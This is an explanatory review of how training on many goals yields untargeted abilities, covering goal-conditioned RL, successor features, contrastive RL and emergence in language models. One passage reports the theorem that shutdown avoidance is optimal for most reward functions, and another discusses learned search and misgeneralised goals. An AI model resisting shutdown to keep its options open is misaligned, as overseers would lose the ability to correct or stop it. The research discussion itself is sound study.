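# Training on many goals and the abilities it produces without targeting them

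## Goals, transfer and what counts as an untargeted ability

Developers choose the tasks that AI systems are trained on, but the systems often learn to do other things too. For example, language models trained only to continue text could also translate between languages, and agents rewarded for one set of tasks in a simulated world can complete tasks they have never tried. These are untargeted abilities, meaning that nobody designed a training task or reward to produce them.

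One explanation for untargeted abilities is that a system trained on many different goals has little room to learn a separate trick for each. Training therefore favours knowledge that several goals share, and that knowledge may also serve goals nobody set. One of the two main alternative views is that a single demanding objective would produce the same general competence. The other is that models gain mainly what they practised in training, and some abilities seem surprising because people have not looked closely enough at what the training contained.

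### One grid, one goal, then many

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error, using a number called the reward to mark success. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces Banyan, a small, walled grid world where the agent moves around and tries to make a particular object out of others it finds there.

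The state is the arrangement of walls, objects and agent at a given moment. The agent has eight actions: four moves, staying put, picking up, dropping, and a "toggle" that transforms whatever is on its square. Fixed rules determine the next state. Two objects placed side by side may merge into a third, and the same pair always merges in the same way. The reward is +1 when the agent makes the target object and −1 when it wastes a needed ingredient on the wrong merge. An attempt, called an episode, ends after either event or when time runs out. A trajectory is the step-by-step record of the agent's observations, actions and rewards.

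A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In symbols, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. In practice the policy is usually a neural network. The agent plays many episodes, and a typical algorithm then adjusts the network's weights so that actions which turned out better than expected become more probable.

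Suppose the target and the floor plan never changed. An agent could score perfectly by memorising one route and one recipe, and it would earn exactly the same reward as an agent that had worked out how everything in the grid combines. In Banyan the agent instead receives a description of the target along with its view of the grid. The policy becomes $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, with the goal $g$ as a second input, and training averages over goals:

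$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim p(g)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t(g)\Big].$$

This is a goal-conditioned policy. The corresponding learned function, which estimates success from any state for any goal, is called a universal value function. The right move on a given grid now depends on the goal, and since the agent never sees the recipe, it has to learn from experience what each merge leads to.

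Transfer is the effect of training on some tasks on performance at others. To measure it, researchers keep some tasks out of training. If the agent gets no further training before it meets these held-out tasks, the transfer is zero-shot. Seth and colleagues trained agents on one collection of tasks, $d_1$, switched them to a new one, $d_2$, and computed the gap

$$\Delta_2 = S_{\text{start}}(d_2) - S_{\text{end}}(d_1),$$

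where $S$ is the success rate. A gap near zero means that the agent starts the new tasks at the level it had reached on the old ones. The more varied the first collection, the closer the gap came to zero, whether the variety lay in the floor plans, in the objects or in the shape of the recipes. Variety in the recipes' shape helped in further ways. It also improved later performance on the first collection, which the other two kinds did not visibly do. Seth and colleagues put this down to the order of steps: a new floor plan leaves that order intact, while a new recipe shape demands another. So a count of training goals is a poor measure of goal diversity, which is a matter of how much the goals differ.

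Learning one task can also harm another in the same network, which is called interference. In a companion experiment where the agent pushes objects around a plane, training on a second collection lowered success on the first by about 0.8 if the first had held a single recipe, and hardly at all if it had held a thousand. Over a longer run of ten collections, however, more variety lowered success on the last one. Agents that trained on 16 floor plans and 16 recipe shapes per collection reached 94% on the last collection, while agents that trained on 256 of each reached 81%. The latter group's success on the first collection had meanwhile risen from 77% to 93% without further practice on it. Larger networks showed the same pattern. The agents trained on more variety seem to have kept learning what all the collections had in common, at the expense of what was particular to the newest.

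Success on a held-out recipe is transfer, but it is a weak example of an untargeted ability because the designers built the reward scheme to produce agents that make objects from recipes. Abilities further from what they intended are more interesting examples.

### More attempts, more tasks, more worlds

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to distinguish the several meanings of "more diverse training". It defines a world, or environment, as a set of executable rules that specify the possible states, the available actions, how states change, what the agent observes and what feedback it receives. A task is a goal within a world, together with constraints, starting conditions and a check for success.

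In Banyan, letting the agent try the same recipe another million times adds trajectories. Adding recipes or rearranging the starting objects adds tasks. Changing which objects merge, or hiding part of the grid, makes a new world. What matters is whether the agent could notice the difference. For two worlds $E$ and $E'$, Zhang and colleagues define a distance

$$d(E, E') = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi} D\big(P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E),\; P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E')\big),$$

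where $z_{1:H}$ is everything the agent observes, does and receives over $H$ steps, $\Pi$ is a set of policies used as probes, and $D$ compares two probability distributions. If the distance is zero, the two programs are one world as far as those probes can tell, however different their code.

Zhang and colleagues argue that only a supply of new worlds trains an agent to adapt when the rules change. Their position paper supports this claim more with definitions and reasoning than with experiments. They also concede that if an agent will only ever work through one stable interface, training on more tasks within it may bring most of the benefit.

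Training can include more tasks or more worlds without including more goals. Seth and colleagues repeated their ten-collection experiment in Kinetix, a physics game with millions of generated scenes that all have the same goal, to make a green object touch a blue one while avoiding a red one. Variety had much the same effects there as in Banyan even though the goal never changed, which weakens the case for attributing those effects to goals in particular.

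### How language models learn

This vocabulary applies fairly well to language models. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the goal is the user's request.

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next word in an enormous body of text from the words before it. This is the only task anyone specifies, but predicting well across recipes, legal judgments and computer code in effect involves many tasks. Instruction tuning then trains the model on requests paired with good responses, so that it answers a question when it might otherwise have continued with more questions.

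Reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards is then added. A verifiable environment, meaning a program that generates problems and checks answers, replaces the grid. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a set-up in which the model writes 16 attempts at each programming problem. A program that passes every test earns 1 and anything else earns 0, and training then makes the successful attempts more probable. If all 16 fail, they earn the same reward, so the model can't learn from comparing them.

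In-context learning does not change the network. The user puts an instruction or a few worked examples into the prompt, and the model continues the pattern. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) focuses on this ability in GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. The paper leaves open whether a model that does this learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it saw in pretraining. Much of the later argument about untargeted abilities depends on this unresolved question.

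### Two things people call "emergent"

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, found researchers using "emergent" both for sudden jumps in performance and for abilities that a model had no explicit training in. The best-known definition, from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, fits the first use. Under it, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. This definition doesn't depend on what the developers were aiming at. Sharp emergence is a clearer name for the sudden appearance of an ability as training, model size or diversity grows, and it can happen to an ability that developers trained for directly.

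In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, an ability that the reward targeted still appeared abruptly. They invented a small programming language for a puzzle about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, and picked a family of puzzles that a model with four billion parameters (adjustable weights) failed in all of 128 attempts. Because there were no successes to reward, they first gave partial credit for each test passed, then switched to all-or-nothing rewards. The model solved under 1% of the puzzles for about 450 training steps, then its success rate jumped to nearly 100%. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives the same pattern mathematically for training on a mixture of short and long problems. While the model almost never solves the long problems, it learns almost nothing from its rare lucky guesses on them, but practice on the short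 ones keeps improving the internal features that the long ones will need.

Translation in GPT-3 is the opposite case. Brown and colleagues trained models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters to predict text, with no translation objective, and translation improved smoothly as the models got larger.

A model may still see examples of a task that no training objective targets. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) found that the training text of PaLM, a Google language model, accidentally included over 30 million translated sentence pairs in 44 languages. When they removed such pairs and trained a one-billion-parameter version, its translation from widely used languages into English dropped by 7.4 points on BLEU, a standard 100-point measure of translation quality. With eight billion parameters, the drop was about 2 or 3 points, so the accidental examples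 explain part of the ability, and less of it in the larger model.

Rogers and Luccioni (2023) argue in *Position* that "not explicitly trained" might mean either that the training data held nothing relevant or only that the developers did not know relevant data was there. They see no evidence for any ability of the first kind, and they think proof is impossible for commercial models whose training data is secret. Calling an ability untargeted, meaning that nobody designed training to produce it, is a weaker claim than saying the data held nothing relevant. It is also much easier to establish, but it leaves open where the ability came from.

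Whether an ability seems to appear suddenly can depend on how it is scored. Krakauer and colleagues cite three-digit addition, where a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. An answer counts only if every digit is right. If the answer has three digits and errors in each are independent, the score is the cube of the accuracy per digit, so those scores correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. Given how much larger the last model is, accuracy per digit seems to rise steadily. Rogers and Luccioni add that with so few model sizes on the chart, nobody can distinguish a sudden jump from a gradual rise.

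A more recent ability appeared earlier than expected and, by its developer's account, was not targeted. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, on turning known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. The company's previous model had managed this twice in several hundred attempts, and the new one did it 181 times. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model for this, and they credit general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Outsiders cannot check the training data, though, and coding is closely related to the tested skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a smaller advance on a broader measure. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one scale and put the model roughly seven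 months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen. Epoch AI thought the advance was much less clear in finding flaws than in exploiting them, because earlier models were already good at finding them.

### Where the views part

The three views disagree first about whether breadth itself produces the untargeted abilities. Adding tasks adds data but also raises the odds that some training task resembles the test. Sun and colleagues tried to teach models a hard family of puzzles by training them on easier ones first. After learning basic puzzles, one group of models practised matching patterns in the tape, and another practised reading the tape as a number, which was about equally difficult. The target family also involves spotting sequences, and the first group went on to master it almost completely, while the second made no progress on it. A broad training set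 might therefore succeed simply because it is likely to include a task similar to the test.

They also disagree about how far transfer reaches. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls. It solved 60–70% of problems that combined two features it had only practised separately, such as a moving box and gravity, up from almost none before training. Its success rate fell to single digits on harder versions of familiar problems, and stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding starting conditions that make the ball repeat its path exactly. People who think models gain mainly what they practised would expect these limits, but those who believe in broad training can reply that six families of bouncing-ball problems are not broad.

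Rogers and Luccioni point out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models that used a thousandth of the computing power, but on an evaluation the developers had picked in advance. On tests that nobody had planned for, even results from models that used half the computing power could be too little to extrapolate from. Developers mostly haven't planned tests for untargeted abilities, so a forecast based on the diversity of training goals would have to work for abilities that nobody has yet thought to test.

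## How one network learns to serve many goals

Experience from pursuing one goal is often relevant to others. A robot that bumps into a wall on the way to its charger gains information that could help it reach other places. Whether it does help depends on the design of the learning system. Some systems share only experience between goals, while others also share a description of the world or learned behaviour.

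### Many predictors, one stream of experience

Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, described a robot that runs many small learners at once, which they call demons. Each demon learns the answer to one question, such as how long the robot has before it hits an obstacle, or which movements would bring the most light to its front sensor. The answer takes the form of a general value function,

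$$q(s,a;\pi,\gamma,r,z)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} r(S_k)+z(S_T)\;\Big|\;S_t=s,\,A_t=a\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy the question asks about, $r$ is a reward for each step, $\gamma$ sets the chance of stopping in each state and so the stopping time $T$, and $z$ is a final reward on stopping. To ask how long the robot has before a collision, the designer sets $r$ to 1 and $z$ to 0 and stops the count at the obstacle, so that the total is simply the number of steps.

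The robot can follow only one policy at a time, but its demons must learn about many. Off-policy learning lets a demon learn about one policy from data that another policy produced. In one experiment, the robot turned on the spot at random for 100,000 time steps while eight demons each learned to maximise a different sensor reading, and all eight came close to optimal. A single demon that controlled the robot while it learned needed about 25,000 steps. Training eight in turn would therefore have taken about 200,000 steps, so sharing the experience halved the number needed. Sutton and colleagues thought that thousands more demons could have learned from the same data.

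The demons share little besides data. Each has its own weights, so a demon that has learned to face the charging station doesn't help a new one learn to face a window. A designer can use one demon's answer in another's question, but has to think of the connection first. In *Acquiring a Broad Range of Empirical Knowledge in Real Time* (Modayil, White and colleagues, 2012), a robot made thousands of accurate predictions ten times a second from one shared set of input features. But with this design, the only way to handle a goal nobody had listed is to train another predictor.

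### One function for every goal

In *Universal Value Function Approximators* (2015), Schaul, Horgan and colleagues replaced the collection of predictors with one universal value function, $V(s,g;\theta)$, which uses the same weights $\theta$ for every goal. The function estimates how much reward the agent will collect from state $s$ if it pursues goal $g$ as well as possible. In most of their experiments, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and later rewards counted for less, so the function in effect measured closeness to the goal. If rewards lose 10% of their value with each step of delay, a state one step from the goal has a value of 1 and a state five steps away has a value of about 0.66.

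Suppose someone wrote all these values in a table, with a row for each state and a column for each goal. The table would be large but repetitive, because two goals in the same room have nearly the same column. Schaul and colleagues used this repetition to split the function into two parts:

$$V(s,g;\theta)\approx\phi(s)^{\top}\psi(g).$$

Here $\phi(s)$, the state embedding, is a short list of numbers that describes the state, and $\psi(g)$, the goal embedding, is a list of the same length that describes the goal. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the value of the state for that goal. In a simplified case with two rooms, a state near the door of the left room might have the embedding (0.9, 0.6), a goal in the left room (1, 0) and a goal in the right room (0, 1). The state's value is then 0.9 for the left-room goal and 0.6 for the right-room goal. If a new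 goal appears in the right room and the network gives it an embedding close to (0, 1), every state already has a sensible value for it.

In the first stage of training, a standard matrix method finds embeddings that reproduce the known entries of the table. In the second, two neural networks learn to produce those embeddings from descriptions of the state and the goal. This was about ten times faster than training the whole function in a single stage. An example about any goal can improve the state embedding, which all goals use, so training on one goal can help with others. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) credits this sharing with better generalization and less need for data. Schaul and colleagues tested embeddings of three numbers in a grid of four rooms. Although nobody had labelled the rooms, one number roughly separated the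 middles of rooms from their corners, and the other two together encoded which room it was.

Their tests on unseen goals gave mixed results. They scored behaviour from 0% for random moves to 100% for optimal ones. In a small room with deadly lava squares, they trained on a random half of the possible goals, and the function did well enough to be useful on the other half. In the four-room grid, they trained on goals in three rooms, and the function scored 24%, give or take 8 points, on goals in the fourth. That score depended on the agent having encountered the fourth room's states while pursuing other goals, and on the two networks sharing some of their layers. A little further training helped much more. In a three-room world, a function that had already learned other goals did well on new ones after 1,000 samples, compared with 100,000 for a function that started from scratch.

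Schaul and colleagues also tried the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, where each goal was to eat a particular pellet. A function trained on 29 pellets produced value maps for five others that resembled the maps of demons trained directly on those five, but they gave no success rate. In most of the grid experiments, they had supplied the correct values. Learning from the agent's own estimates was less stable, and it generalized well only once training had covered about a quarter of all state-goal pairs.

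Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, describe this kind of generalization as interpolation, and the results fit. The function did much better on goals that fell between those it was trained on than on goals outside that range. People who think models gain mainly what they were trained on would expect this. Arora (2024), in *Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators*, extended the method to choices between courses of action that last several steps, and reported better results than the original.

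### Failures relabelled as successes

A universal value function still needs some successes to learn from. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) showed how to get them from failures. The paper's simplest example is a row of bits. The agent flips one bit per step and receives −1 for every step that does not produce the target row. With 40 bits there are about a trillion rows, so an agent that flips bits at random will almost never receive any reward except −1.

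Suppose an agent starts with the four bits 0000 and has to reach 1111 by flipping one bit at a time. It flips the first bit, then the third, then the third again, then the second, and runs out of time at 1100. The agent has failed, but the same four steps would have succeeded if the goal had been 1100.

| Step | Before | Bit flipped | After | Reward if the goal is 1111 | Reward if the goal is 1100 |
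|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | first | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1000 | third | 1010 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1010 | third | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1000 | second | 1100 | −1 | 0 |

The algorithm stores both versions of the episode in a memory and trains the network on examples drawn from that memory. The relabelled version is valid training data because the goal affects which actions the agent takes but not what those actions do. For example, flipping the second bit turns 1000 into 1100 whatever the agent's goal is. As in Horde, the training method has to be off-policy, because the agent was not pursuing the goal given in the relabelled episode.

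Because the goal is an input to the network, practice at reaching 1100 can also help with 1111. The same rule works for both goals, which is to flip a bit that differs from the target. A standard algorithm solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits without relabelling, but easily solved 50 bits with it. The agent also gets a rough curriculum that no one has to design, because the states it reaches by accident are easy at first and become harder as it improves.

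Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a target position. The standard algorithm learned none of the three tasks. With relabelling, it learned all of them almost perfectly if the substitute goals were well chosen. The best choice was a handful of states that the arm reached later in the same episode. States picked at random from all of training worked worst, so adding goals helped only when the recorded actions led to them.

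They also tested whether training on many goals helps when only one matters. Relabelling still helped a great deal when every episode had the same goal. Learning was faster still when the goals varied, so they recommended training on many goals even to people who care about only one. This directly supports the view that breadth helps, but the evidence comes from three tasks with one robot arm, where every goal was a position for a single object. Later experiments on exploration with a single hard goal have also challenged the advice. The comparison also does not isolate training on a single goal, because relabelling creates extra goals even when the agent is always given the same one.

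### Old behaviour for new goals

If an agent has already learned several policies, it may be able to serve a new goal by working out which of them suits it best. Trying each one would be slow. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the trials by separating what a policy brings about from how much the current goal values it. They assume that the expected reward at each step is a weighted sum of measurable features,

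$$r(s,a,s')=\phi(s,a,s')^{\top}\mathbf{w},$$

where $\phi$ now lists the features of a step and $\mathbf{w}$ holds the goal's weights. The successor features $\psi^{\pi}(s,a)$ are the totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ and then follows policy $\pi$, with later steps counting for less. The value of the policy for any goal is then

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top}\mathbf{w}.$$

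Barreto and colleagues give the example of an agent that produces goods whose prices change. Suppose the features are units of chairs and tables, and the agent has learned a chair-making policy with successor features (10, 2) and a table-making policy with (3, 8). A new goal has weights (0.2, 0.8), so a table is now worth four times as much as a chair. The chair-making policy scores $10\times0.2+2\times0.8=3.6$, and the table-making policy scores $3\times0.2+8\times0.8=7.0$. The agent chooses to make tables without any training on the new goal. If the agent isn't given the weights, it can estimate them from the rewards it receives, which is much easier than learning a new policy.

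The agent can repeat this comparison in every state:

$$\pi(s)\in\arg\max_a\,\max_i\,Q^{\pi_i}(s,a).$$

Barreto and colleagues call this generalized policy improvement. An agent might start with one old policy and switch to another once the other is expected to earn more reward. They proved that the combined policy is never worse than the best of the old ones, apart from a penalty for errors in the estimates. It can be better than all of them when different policies are best in different states.

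A further theorem limits how far the combined policy can fall short of the optimum for the new goal. If the agent has optimal policies for goals with weights $\mathbf{w}_j$ and faces a new goal $\mathbf{w}_i$, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\min_j\lVert\mathbf{w}_i-\mathbf{w}_j\rVert+\epsilon\Big),$$

where $\gamma$ is now the discount on later rewards, $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size the features can have and $\epsilon$ is the error in the estimated values. The important term is the distance to the nearest goal the agent has trained on. Ten thousand training goals packed closely together give no better guarantee for a distant goal than one of them would, whereas a few that are well spread out can cover the whole space. This is a mathematical version of the difference between goal diversity and the number of goals.

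However, the guarantee is loose. Suppose the agent learned to make chairs when only chairs had value, with weights (1, 0), and tables when only tables did, with weights (0, 1). The new goal is 0.28 away from the nearer of these two goals. Even with perfect estimates, the theorem then allows a loss of up to about 69% of the highest score possible given the size of the features. The theorem also supports the view that models gain mainly what they were trained on, since it guarantees good performance only close to the training goals.

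Barreto and colleagues gave an agent 250 tasks in a row in the same four rooms, with each task changing the rewards for picking up three kinds of object. Their method earned more than twice the average reward of one that reused old policies whole, which in turn earned roughly twice as much as an agent that learned without such reuse. They also trained a simulated arm to reach four targets, and its performance on eight others improved as it practised those four. But this is weak evidence for abilities that nobody had in mind, because the features the researchers supplied were the distances to all 12 targets, including the eight used for testing.

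Goals that reward something no feature tracks are harder to handle. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extended the guarantees to some of these goals and found that the method produced good policies for unseen tasks almost immediately. But the agent still builds its response from behaviour it has already learned, so it won't get through a door if none of its policies ever opens one.

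### Goals without rewards

Relabelling turns the states an agent happens to reach into goals. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extended this idea in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* by training agents without a reward function. The agent records its trajectories, and training repeatedly draws a state and action from them, along with a state the agent reached later in the same trajectory and a state from a random point in the data. A network learns to distinguish the later state from the random one.

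The network's score is again a product of two embeddings, $f(s,a,g)=\phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(g)$. Training raises the score for real futures and lowers it for random states by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(f(s,a,g^{+}))+\log(1-\sigma(f(s,a,g^{-})))\big],$$

where $g^{+}$ is the real future, $g^{-}$ is the random state and $\sigma$ converts a score into a probability. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the best possible score is

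$$f^{*}(s,a,g)=\log\frac{p(g\text{ later}\mid s,a)}{p(g)}.$$

The numerator is the probability that the agent is at $g$ at a randomly chosen later time, with nearer times more likely to be chosen. The denominator is how common $g$ is in the data overall. Suppose a doorway makes up 1% of the random states, but 4% of the later states after a step to the left and 2% after a step to the right. The scores are then $\log 4$ and $\log 2$, so an agent trying to reach the doorway should go left. The doorway's overall frequency doesn't affect this choice, because it divides both probabilities equally. By learning to distinguish actual future states from random ones, the network has therefore learned a goal-conditioned value function.

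In 2022 tests, this method was the only one of four that learned to move an object between bins when the agent received exact positions. When the agent saw only camera images, the method succeeded less than half the time on the bin task and on a pushing task, but the other methods made no progress on either.

### What deeper networks could do with the same goals

Networks in reinforcement learning have usually had between two and five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used contrastive reinforcement learning to train much deeper ones on ten tasks with simulated arms, four-legged "ants" and humanoids. Most of the goals were places to reach or positions to move an object to. The score was the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent close to its goal.

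Wang and colleagues summarise the gains from deeper networks as 2-fold to 50-fold. Going from 4 to 64 layers raised the score from 308 to 762 when an arm had to push an object, and from about 13 to 649 when a humanoid had to reach a location. In the largest humanoid maze the score rose about 1,050-fold, but only because the shallow network's score was almost zero. The deep network still averaged only 59 steps out of 1,000 near the goal. The number of weights alone doesn't explain the gains, since networks with 8 narrow layers outperformed much wider networks with 4 layers on all three tasks where the researchers compared them.

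Behaviour changed along with the scores. With a 4-layer network, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 layers it walked upright. In a U-shaped maze, the humanoid struggled at the wall and collapsed when its network had 64 layers. With 256 layers, it folded forward and launched itself over the wall, or sat on top and wriggled across. Scores in this maze kept improving when Wang and colleagues used 1,024 layers in the networks that evaluate actions and 512 in the one that chooses them. On several tasks, most of the improvement came at one depth, such as 8 layers in a large ant maze.

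This looks like sharp emergence, but the experiments covered only a few depths, mostly doublings. The score also counts only time near the goal, so it doesn't reflect getting close to success. Walking and climbing are also untargeted abilities in a modest sense. Nobody rewarded either one, but both are means to goals the agents trained on.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in several ways. In one maze, the ant must first move away from its goal. The 4-layer network rated places by their straight-line distance from the goal, despite the wall in between, while the 64-layer network's ratings followed the path through the maze. In another test, they trained ants only on journeys of up to 3 units and then set goals up to 6 units away. Shallow networks reached only the easiest of these goals, while 64-layer networks sometimes reached the hardest. The deep networks had apparently learned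 to join short journeys into long ones, a form of transfer that the four-room experiments of 2015 barely achieved.

The researchers also separated learning from exploration by having one network collect all the data for two others, one deep and one shallow. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one on data collected by a deep network, but both did badly on data collected by a shallow network. The deep networks therefore needed varied experience, and the shallow ones could not make full use of it.

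Networks of every depth received the same goals, so the range of goals did not cause the difference between a humanoid that falls and one that vaults. Wang and colleagues did not vary that range, so we can't tell from their study how much of it the deep networks needed. Adding layers brought little or no improvement to several standard algorithms that learn by updating one value estimate from the next, even with relabelling. When agents learned from a fixed set of recordings, contrastive learning did much worse with 64 layers than with 4 in two of three environments.

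### Skills that no goal names

Walking is useful for reaching nearly any destination, so an agent practises it whichever destination it is given. The same can happen with opening doors. If a building has 100 possible goals, 80 of them behind a closed door, an agent that attempts each goal ten times has 800 occasions to open the door. If one network serves all the goals, door opening could become its best-trained skill, even though the agent is never rewarded for opening doors. The skill would also help the agent reach a new goal behind the same door.

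Andrychowicz and colleagues at first couldn't train a robot arm to lift a box to a target in the air unless they started half the training episodes with the box already in its grip. They later found that the arm could learn without this help if some of the targets were on the table, probably because these easier targets taught it to reach the box and move it, which it also had to do before it could lift the box.

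A skill can be shared this way only if the network treats the door as the same problem whatever lies behind it, which Horde's separate predictors could not do. If half the goals required the agent to keep the door shut, interference between the goals might cancel some of the benefit. A single goal behind ten doors would also provide plenty of practice, so shared skills fit the view that one demanding objective is enough about as well as they fit the case for training on many. But with many goals, the agent has to open doors in more varied circumstances, so it is less likely to learn a trick that works in only one of them.

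Keeping options open may be the most widely shared skill of all. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define an agent's power in a state as its ability to achieve a range of goals from there. They measure it by averaging the best achievable value $V^{*}_{R}$ over many reward functions $R$:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

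Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for where the agent already is, and the fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average value of one such number. An agent that can stay where it is or move to one other state and remain there has a power of 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers. An agent that could choose any of nine states to remain in would have a power of 0.9.

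The same reasoning shows that some behaviours are optimal for most goals. Suppose an agent reaches a fork where the left path leads to one final state and the right path leads to either of two others. If the agent cares only about where it ends up, and each final state is equally likely to be the best, going right is optimal for two thirds of the possible goals. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this result for environments where one choice gives the agent a copy of everything the other choice offers, plus more. Many environments where someone can shut the agent down have this structure, because shutdown leads to one outcome while continued operation leaves several available. In those environments, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.

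If designers chose training goals from as broad a range as the theorem covers, most of the goals would presumably reward keeping options open, and one network trained on all of them would get a lot of practice at doing so. Turner and colleagues did not prove this, because their theorem is about optimal policies, each for a single reward function. They left the extension to learned policies for future work. A trained network is rarely optimal, and it may never have learned that shutdown can be avoided.

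The choice of goals matters too. Turner and colleagues point out that if every goal rewarded the shutdown state, that state would have the most power by their measure. Real training goals are not random draws from all possible reward functions, so developers could include many that reward stopping when asked. The theorem also can't show whether an agent would keep its options open to a harmful degree. Turner and colleagues wrote the paper partly in response to researchers who thought such worries came from treating machines as people. It shows that the tendency to keep options open can arise from the structure of an environment, without any human-like drive.

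### Does variety favour planning?

A network might learn one general method for working out what to do instead of many separate skills. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) discuss networks that learn to search, which means considering possible actions or plans and picking those that score well on an objective represented inside the network. They argue that diverse tasks favour learning to search. A network with limited room can memorise the route through one maze, but a procedure for finding routes would take less room than thousands of memorised ones.

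They raise a counterexample themselves. If training strongly favours short programs, a general maze-solving procedure might be shorter than the route through even one complicated maze, so a single demanding task could be enough. They also say that researchers understand very little about when networks learn to search, and that it is unclear whether a system needs search to pursue a goal coherently.

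Good behaviour on many goals doesn't prove that an agent is searching, either. Hubinger and colleagues define search by what happens inside a system, and note that a bottle cap reliably keeps water in without searching for anything. An agent with a goal-conditioned value function can pick the action with the highest value for its current goal without considering any plans. The 64-layer ants might have found their way through mazes like this, since their networks' value estimates already followed the correct path.

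The difference matters most when the agent faces something new. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, its navigation skill might transfer, but the agent might use it to reach the red objects instead of the doors. Training with doors of many colours would prevent this confusion, but only if someone thought to vary the colour. Whether such an agent searches or looks up values, it may need information about what its actions do. A more recent theorem sets out when success at many goals requires a world model.

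## The argument that many goals force an agent to learn how its world works

Agents can learn to reach many goals without anyone giving them a model of their surroundings. Researchers disagree about how far such methods, called model-free, can go. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent that keeps sensing and reacting doesn't need an internal one.

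Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent must have a model of its world, at least implicitly, if it can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals. Its behaviour contains enough information to predict what its actions will do. If training on many goals produces agents like this, it also gives them knowledge they could use for goals they weren't trained on. This is the strongest theoretical argument that breadth of training causes general competence.

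The term "world model" has several meanings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists generative video models and learned simulators among them, and says that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model. Richens and colleagues define a world model narrowly, as an estimate of how likely each next state is after each action, with a limit on the error. They point out that the good regulator theorem of 1970 proves much less than it is supposed to, which is that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. A policy that takes the same action in every state could count as a model under the theorem.

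### The agents and goals the theorem covers

The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ is $P_{ss'}(a)$. These probabilities stay the same over time, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees which state it is in. Its policy is deterministic, so it takes the same action whenever the goal and history are the same.

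A simple goal consists of a set of states or actions and a time, which can be now, the next step, or eventually. Richens and colleagues combine simple goals, in sequence or as alternatives, into composite goals. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen and then the living room, or the living room and then the kitchen, before returning to its charger. The goal depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence, which is three for the cleaning robot.

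The failure rate $\delta$ measures how far the agent may fall short of the best possible policy. For every composite goal $\psi$ up to depth $n$, the agent's policy $\pi$ must satisfy

$$P(\psi \text{ achieved}\mid \pi)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}P(\psi \text{ achieved}\mid \pi').$$

If the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.25, the agent must achieve it at least 60% of the time. If even the best policy would rarely achieve a goal, the agent can fail at it most of the time and still meet the requirement.

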